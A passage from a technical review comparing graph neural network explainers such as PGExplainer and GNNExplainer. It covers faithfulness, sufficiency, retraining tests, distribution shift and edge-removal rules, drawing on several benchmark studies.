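PGExplainer's advantage over GNNExplainer holds up better on BA-Community and the molecules. It also appears in both later comparisons on BA-Shapes, but GNNExplainer has scored 99% there, so the advantage depends on the implementation. On the molecules, the only real dataset of the six, PGExplainer leads by 0.15 to 0.35 in all three comparisons. But its standard deviation on the molecules was at least 0.076 in every later experiment, so a user who trains it only once may get an explainer much worse than the average.

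## Do the masks reflect what the model computed?

Recovering the planted motif doesn't establish that a mask is faithful, because a GNN may reach the right label through something else. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Six types of GNN learned to classify random graphs by whether they had one, two, or "three or four" star-shaped motifs attached, and each got at least 99% of the test graphs right. When given the stars alone, without the random graph that had connected them, all six answered "three or four" every time, even for a single star.

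A mask that marks exactly the stars would have a perfect AUC on this task, yet the GNNs do not predict the right class from those edges alone. They may also use the rest of the graph, for instance by comparing the stars with the background. Or their output for isolated stars may be arbitrary, because no training graph consisted only of stars. These GNNs sum all the node vectors, so a small fragment produces an unusually small total. The mask's AUC would be the same in either case.

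Motif recovery can also mislead when a GNN treats one class as the default. In another of Longa and colleagues' datasets, every graph in one class contains either a grid or a house, and every graph in the other class contains both. A GNN can learn to recognize the combination and assign everything else to the first class. Masks with higher motif recovery tended to have higher fidelity for graphs with both motifs, but lower fidelity for graphs with only one, where the masks with the highest fidelity included part of the random background. If the GNN predicts the first class because a motif is missing, no set of existing edges fully explains the prediction.

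### Does the explanation preserve the prediction?

In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) compared seven explainers, none of them their own, on nine graph-classification datasets of molecules, proteins, film collaborations, online discussions and sentences. Their main measure is sufficiency, the share of graphs for which the GNN, a three-layer GCN, predicts the same class from the explanation as from the full graph. They kept the few edges with the highest mask values as the explanation and repeated the test with different numbers of edges.

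No explainer came first on every dataset. Kosan and colleagues recommend GNNExplainer or RCExplainer, which had the highest sufficiency on average. When they compared only the amortized explainers on held-out graphs, PGExplainer consistently did worse than the others. They present these results as curves rather than tables, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gap.

They attribute GNNExplainer's good results partly to its optimizing each mask on the graph it explains, which gives it an advantage in sufficiency but requires more computation. An amortization gap would produce the same pattern. But RCExplainer is amortized too. It trains one neural network and applies it to new graphs, using information about the regions in which the GNN predicts each class. Sharing a network across graphs therefore doesn't always lead to low sufficiency, and PGExplainer's poor results must have at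 least one other cause.

One possible cause is the software, since Kosan and colleagues adapted their versions of PGExplainer and GNNExplainer from the 2021 replication code, in which other researchers had found bugs. Another is that PGExplainer scores edges separately. On the smaller MUTAG dataset, the sufficiency of its explanations sometimes fell as they grew. Kosan and colleagues point out that the effect of adding an edge depends on which edges are already there, and an explainer that misjudges this effect can add an edge that makes the prediction worse.

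### Different masks for the same prediction

Kosan and colleagues also ran five of the seven explainers, including PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, with three random seeds each and compared the ten highest-ranked edges. They measured agreement by the Jaccard similarity, the number of edges in both selections divided by the number in either. In a further test, they kept the explainer and replaced the GCN with three other types of GNN. The table gives the average of the three comparisons in each case:

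| Dataset | PGExplainer, new seed | PGExplainer, new GNN | GNNExplainer, new seed | GNNExplainer, new GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| MUTAG (188 molecules) | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| AIDS (molecules) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Proteins | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| IMDB-B (films) | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

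On Mutagenicity, a similarity of 0.69 means two runs share about eight of their ten edges, and 0.47 means they share about six. Two random selections from an average-sized molecule would score about 0.19. The AIDS scores are high partly because those molecules average only 16 bonds, so any two selections of ten overlap a lot.

PGExplainer's masks vary less between seeds than GNNExplainer's on five of the six datasets. GNNExplainer's sufficiency hardly varied between seeds even though its masks did, so several quite different sets of edges can each preserve a GNN's prediction. Kosan and colleagues conclude that a single explanation is incomplete. For the same reason, high sufficiency does not show that a mask contains the edges the GNN relied on when given the whole graph.

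The columns for a new GNN give more reason to doubt that the masks reflect the model. If they do, replacing the model should usually change them more than restarting the explainer does. For GNNExplainer, replacing the model makes almost no extra difference. For PGExplainer, it makes a large difference on NCI1 and IMDB-B and a small one elsewhere, and on MUTAG a new seed changes the mask more than a new GNN does. The different GNNs may have learned to use the same edges, which would make similar masks correct, but an explainer that mostly ignored the GNN would also produce similar masks.

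### Training a new GNN on the explanations

A GNN's response to a fragment is hard to interpret if the GNN has never been trained on fragments. One solution is to train a new GNN on them. Luong, Da Silva and colleagues (2023) did this on Mutagenicity in *Robust Ante-hoc Graph Explainer using Bilevel Optimization*. They kept each molecule's highest-ranked edges, trained a GNN on these fragments with the original labels, and measured how well it classified molecules. Their own method, RAGE, performed best, followed by GSAT. PGExplainer and GNNExplainer both performed poorly.

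This comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, RAGE, and two of them, Mert Kosan and Ambuj Singh, also worked on GNNX-Bench. RAGE has an advantage because it is optimized for nearly the same thing that the retraining test measures. It repeatedly trains a GNN for a few steps on weighted graphs, checks the GNN on other training graphs, and adjusts the explainer to improve the result. PGExplainer and GNNExplainer instead have to explain an existing GNN.

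RAGE and GSAT both score edges with a shared network, as PGExplainer does, but they train it together with the GNN. The test is therefore not evidence against amortization either.

Kosan and colleagues ran the retraining test on six datasets and added the reverse, in which the new GNN trains on what remains after removing the explanation. Accuracy stayed close to the original even without the highest-ranked edges. They conclude that the explainers hardly capture the real cause of the GNN's predictions. The result doesn't establish this, because the new GNN can learn from information the original didn't use, and faithfulness depends only on what the original used. Suppose the original GNN relied entirely on nitro groups, but mutagenic molecules also tend to have an unusual carbon skeleton. An explainer could correctly mark every nitro group, and a new GNN could still classify the remaining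 graphs from their skeletons.

Retraining can also reward an explainer whose choice of edges hints at the class, because the new GNN can learn to use the hint. One of Kosan and colleagues' results may be an example. When they kept only one edge per molecule, chosen by SubgraphX, the retrained GNN was 1.11 times as accurate on Mutagenicity as the original GNN had been on whole molecules. A single bond is unlikely to explain that accuracy by itself, but the kind of bond SubgraphX picks may reveal the class that the original GNN predicted. Kosan and colleagues caution, however, that their SubgraphX results rest on few graphs and are unreliable.

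*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) also trains a new GNN, but gives it the whole graph and penalizes it for sensitivity to nodes outside the explanation. It then tests the GNN on graphs that differ from the training data, such as heavier molecules. An explanation that identifies real causes should help, because the causes stay the same when other properties change. The score is the percentage improvement in balanced accuracy over an ordinary GNN, so an increase from 0.70 to 0.77 would count as 10%.

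With the true motifs as guidance, the improvement ranged from 3.1% to 10.6% on artificial graphs containing triangles. On a set of 4,592 molecules, it ranged from 2.7% to 10.4% when the test molecules differed in weight, but fell as low as 0.01% when they differed in the number of rotatable bonds. When explanations from eight explainers replaced the true motifs, most brought no improvement on the triangle graphs, but those from PGExplainer and a simple gradient method helped on three of the four test ranges. On the molecules, most explainers helped, though much less than the true motifs did.

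The zeros on the triangle graphs are weak evidence about the explainers. Zhang and colleagues reduce each explainer's masks to the most frequent connected piece of at least three nodes. This was often a three-node path, which occurs almost everywhere, so every node counted as relevant and the guidance had no effect. Their comparison is more neutral than Luong and colleagues' because they were promoting a measure, not a rival explainer. However, the score depends on whether an explanation identifies causes in the data, so a faithful explanation of a GNN that relies on a misleading correlation would score badly.

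### Results depend on the task and the GNN

Longa and colleagues tested ten explainers, including PGExplainer and GNNExplainer, on up to eight types of GNN. For graph classification, their fidelity score combines the effects of keeping only the explanation and of removing it. For node classification, it uses only the first, because removing an explanation could remove the node itself. These explainers achieved the highest score with any GNN:

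| Dataset | What the GNN classifies | Best motif recovery | Best fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | graphs | integrated gradients | PGExplainer |
| Grid-House | graphs | PGExplainer | integrated gradients |
| Stars | graphs | integrated gradients | edge gradients |
| House-Color | graphs | guided backpropagation | PGExplainer |
| BA-Shapes | nodes | Grad-CAM | PGExplainer |
| Infection | nodes | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM |

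PGExplainer is the only method in the table with an explainer network to train; the others use gradients. PGExplainer has the highest fidelity on three datasets, but these are its results with the most favourable GNN. When Longa and colleagues averaged over all GNNs, it led only in motif recovery on Grid-House. GNNExplainer had the best average fidelity on both node datasets.

PGExplainer did very poorly on node classification overall. In the Infection dataset, a node's class depends on how many steps separate it from the nearest infected node. Every mask PGExplainer produced for this dataset had nearly uniform scores, with the highest and lowest differing by less than 0.001, so a filter for uninformative masks discarded them all. This happened with all five types of GNN that the study explained on this dataset.

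The study by Longa and colleagues is limited as evidence about edge masks because it converted every edge mask to a node mask by averaging the values of the edges at each node, which can blur a sharp edge mask. It also used only the best-explained class for each combination of dataset, GNN and explainer. This hides cases where an explainer works for one class and fails for the other, which happened often on House-Color.

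### Molecules with known answers

Luong and colleagues left Mutagenicity out of their test of motif recovery because researchers disagree about its correct explanations. They instead selected real molecules from a chemical database and gave them new labels according to simple rules. The rules involve two chemical groups, lactam (a ring containing an amide) and benzoyl (a benzene ring attached to a carbon–oxygen double bond):

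- In Lactam, a molecule is positive if it has a lactam group.
- In BenLac, it is positive if it has a lactam group but no benzoyl group.
- In BenLacM, every molecule has exactly one of the two groups, and the class says which.

The GNN had five layers and classified nearly all molecules correctly. The table gives each method's AUC, followed by the share of its ten highest-ranked edges that belong to the correct group:

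| Method | Lactam | BenLac | BenLacM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.801 / 51% | 0.517 / 65% | 0.576 / 36% |
| PGExplainer | 0.969 / 87% | 0.733 / 72% | 0.865 / 81% |
| GSAT | 0.977 / 80% | 0.845 / 74% | 0.741 / 71% |
| RAGE | 0.982 / 86% | 0.817 / 87% | 0.929 / 84% |

PGExplainer beats GNNExplainer by 0.17 to 0.29 in AUC. This gap is more credible than RAGE's lead, because Luong and colleagues were promoting RAGE and had no obvious reason to favour either of the other two methods. The result also agrees with the earlier ones on mutagenic molecules, and here the labels follow a known rule.

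BenLac is the hardest of the three for PGExplainer. A positive prediction requires the GNN to find a lactam group and confirm that there is no benzoyl group. Because PGExplainer is local, the score it gives a lactam bond can't depend on a benzoyl group more than five bonds away. However, GNNExplainer can respond to the whole molecule and its AUC is still barely above chance, so locality cannot be the only difficulty.

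GNNExplainer did better than PGExplainer at preserving predictions in GNNX-Bench, but much worse at recovering known chemical groups. Hindsight bias would produce this combination, because a search on one molecule can stop at any fragment that preserves the prediction. The two results come from studies that used different GNNs and datasets, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

### Errors that a trained explainer repeats

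PGExplainer learns from the GNN's responses to graphs with fractional edge weights, although the GNN was trained only on whole graphs. If this distribution shift makes the responses systematically misleading, an amortized explainer like PGExplainer can learn the error during training and repeat it on every graph.

Suppose a GNN adds up signals from all the bonds in a molecule, and the total was always between 8 and 12 in its training data. Training did not determine its output for totals below 5, which happens to be "mutagenic". An explainer that scales every bond's signal to 30% lowers the total to about 3. For mutagenic molecules, this preserves the prediction whether or not the mask gives the nitro group higher scores than other bonds. For harmless molecules, the explainer has to keep the total above 5, and it may do this most easily by giving high scores to background bonds with strong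 signals. Because the explainer uses the same network for every molecule, it then gives high scores to the same kinds of bonds in mutagenic molecules too.

GNNExplainer gets the same misleading responses, but it starts each molecule with a fresh mask, so its error can differ each time. Averaged over many molecules, its masks may look like noise. PGExplainer's error would form a regular pattern, which could easily be mistaken for a finding about the model. The scores on BA-2motifs are consistent with this explanation: with ordinary GNNs, GNNExplainer did about as well as guessing and PGExplainer did far worse. When Spinelli and colleagues trained the GNN to handle masked graphs, this corrected PGExplainer's ranking but barely changed GNNExplainer's score.

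Sharing one explainer network across graphs also offers some protection against accidental solutions. A per-instance search can find a combination of mask weights that happens to preserve one prediction. A combination that works for only one graph does little to reduce the shared network's training loss, so training tends to filter it out, though it does not filter out errors that recur across the dataset.

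### Repairing the masked graphs

MixupExplainer addresses the shift by mixing the explanation with another graph before passing it to the GNN. For nitrobenzene, the GNN might receive the highlighted nitro group with the background of a different molecule. The input is then closer in size to a normal graph, and the prediction depends less on how the GNN treats small fragments. But the added background has to be neutral, because a nitro group in it would make the GNN predict "mutagenic" even when the explanation was empty. Combining pieces of two molecules can also produce a structure that no real molecule has.

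ProxyExplainer (Chen et al., 2024) generates a realistic proxy graph around the explanation, which should bring the input closer to the training data than attaching a random background does. But the generator must not supply the evidence for the prediction. If it learned to add nitro groups whenever the original molecule was mutagenic, the explainer could leave them out of the explanation and still get a low loss.

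STORE (2025) keeps the fractional edges and trains a surrogate model that can handle them. The surrogate can give the explainer more sensible feedback than the original GNN does, but the mask then describes the surrogate. If the two models agree on whole graphs for different reasons, the mask may not reflect what the original GNN computed. L2X has the same drawback.

All three approaches can be combined with PGExplainer's scoring network because they change the feedback it trains on but not how it computes scores. A higher AUC after such a change would show better motif recovery, but the new masks would also have to do better in tests on the original GNN to show better faithfulness.

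Those tests also give the GNN altered graphs, so they have their own distribution shift. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* lists several attempts to correct this. GInX-Eval retrains the GNN on the altered graphs, while Robust Fidelity and F-Fidelity randomize or fine-tune the evaluation.

### What counts as removing an edge

Even without a distribution shift, a fidelity score depends on how edges are removed. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* distinguishes two ways to do this. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph, so the GNN recalculates everything that depends on the number of neighbours. Message suppression keeps the edge but sets its message to zero.

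A node that averages the messages 9, 3 and 3 from its three neighbours gets 5. Deleting the edge that carries the 9 leaves two messages with an average of 3. Setting that message to zero instead leaves three messages, 0, 3 and 3, with an average of 2. GraphMask replaces the message with a learned baseline. If the baseline is 6, the average becomes 4.

| Treatment of the first edge | GNN that averages | GNN that adds |
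|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 5 | 15 |
| Delete the edge | 3 | 6 |
| Set the message to zero | 2 | 6 |
| Replace the message with 6 | 4 | 12 |

The paper proves that deletion and suppression are equivalent for GNNs that add messages up, such as GIN. They can differ for a GCN, which scales messages according to the number of neighbours, and for GATv2, which scales them by attention weights that must be recalculated when an edge is deleted. GraphMask's rule can differ from both even in GIN, as the last column shows, because its baseline is not generally zero.

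To measure how much this matters, the researchers used integrated gradients to build two rankings of the edges, one based on each rule. They tested both rankings under both rules by removing up to half the edges, highest-ranked first, and recording how far the GNN's score for its original class fell. Nine combinations of dataset and GIN served as controls, and on all of them the two rules agreed to within rounding error.

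For the GCN and GATv2 models, which ranking did better depended on the testing rule in 10 of 11 combinations. In nine of those 10, each ranking did better under the rule used to build it. On Mutagenicity with a GCN, for example, the deletion-based ranking led by 0.89 when the researchers deleted edges but trailed by 0.22 when they suppressed messages.

The researchers repeated the experiment with GNNExplainer. Each mask did better under its own rule in only four of the 11 combinations, but in seven, the same GNNExplainer ranking scored differently under the two rules. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, so the researchers call this part exploratory. They did not test PGExplainer or GraphMask.

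The scores also depend on whether the researchers measure the GNN's raw output or the probability, and on whether removing a bond blocks messages in one direction or both. On BA-2motifs with a GCN, GNNExplainer's ranking scored higher under suppression when they measured the raw output, but higher under deletion when they measured the probability.

The rule for removing edges matters especially for GraphMask, which trains its gates by replacing each dropped message with a baseline. GraphMask may score poorly in a test that deletes edges only because the GNN needs those edges to be present, even if it doesn't need their particular messages. Testing with GraphMask's own baseline would avoid this mismatch but favour GraphMask over explainers trained under another rule. A comparison is more convincing if the ranking holds under several rules.

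### Which comparisons isolate amortization?

An experiment can isolate the effect of sharing an explainer network across graphs only if it keeps the GNN, objective, removal rule and mask sampling method the same. Comparing PGExplainer with GNNExplainer does not isolate this effect, because they also differ in their losses and in how they produce masks. The rankings in GNNX-Bench and in Longa and colleagues' study, and Luong and colleagues' results on molecules, therefore compare complete methods. Luong and colleagues' comparison of PGExplainer with RAGE also changes the GNN.

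GraphMask's star-graph experiment is closer to a controlled comparison, because its amortized and non-amortized versions have the same objective and type of gate. It is also the only one of these comparisons where the edges the GNN must use are known. But the amortized version's gates have restricted inputs as well as shared weights, so the improvement can't be attributed to either change alone. Wang and colleagues' results for ReFine before and after fine-tuning also hold most of the design constant, but they mainly measure how well the mask preserves the prediction, which fine-tuning directly optimizes.

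A cleaner test of PGExplainer would replace its scoring network with a freely adjustable score for each edge and leave everything else unchanged. These scores would be optimized separately on each test graph until the loss stopped falling. The difference in loss between the two versions would estimate the amortization gap. Comparing their masks on a task like the star graphs, where the GNN's computation is known, would show whether closing that gap makes the explanations more faithful or only better at preserving the prediction.
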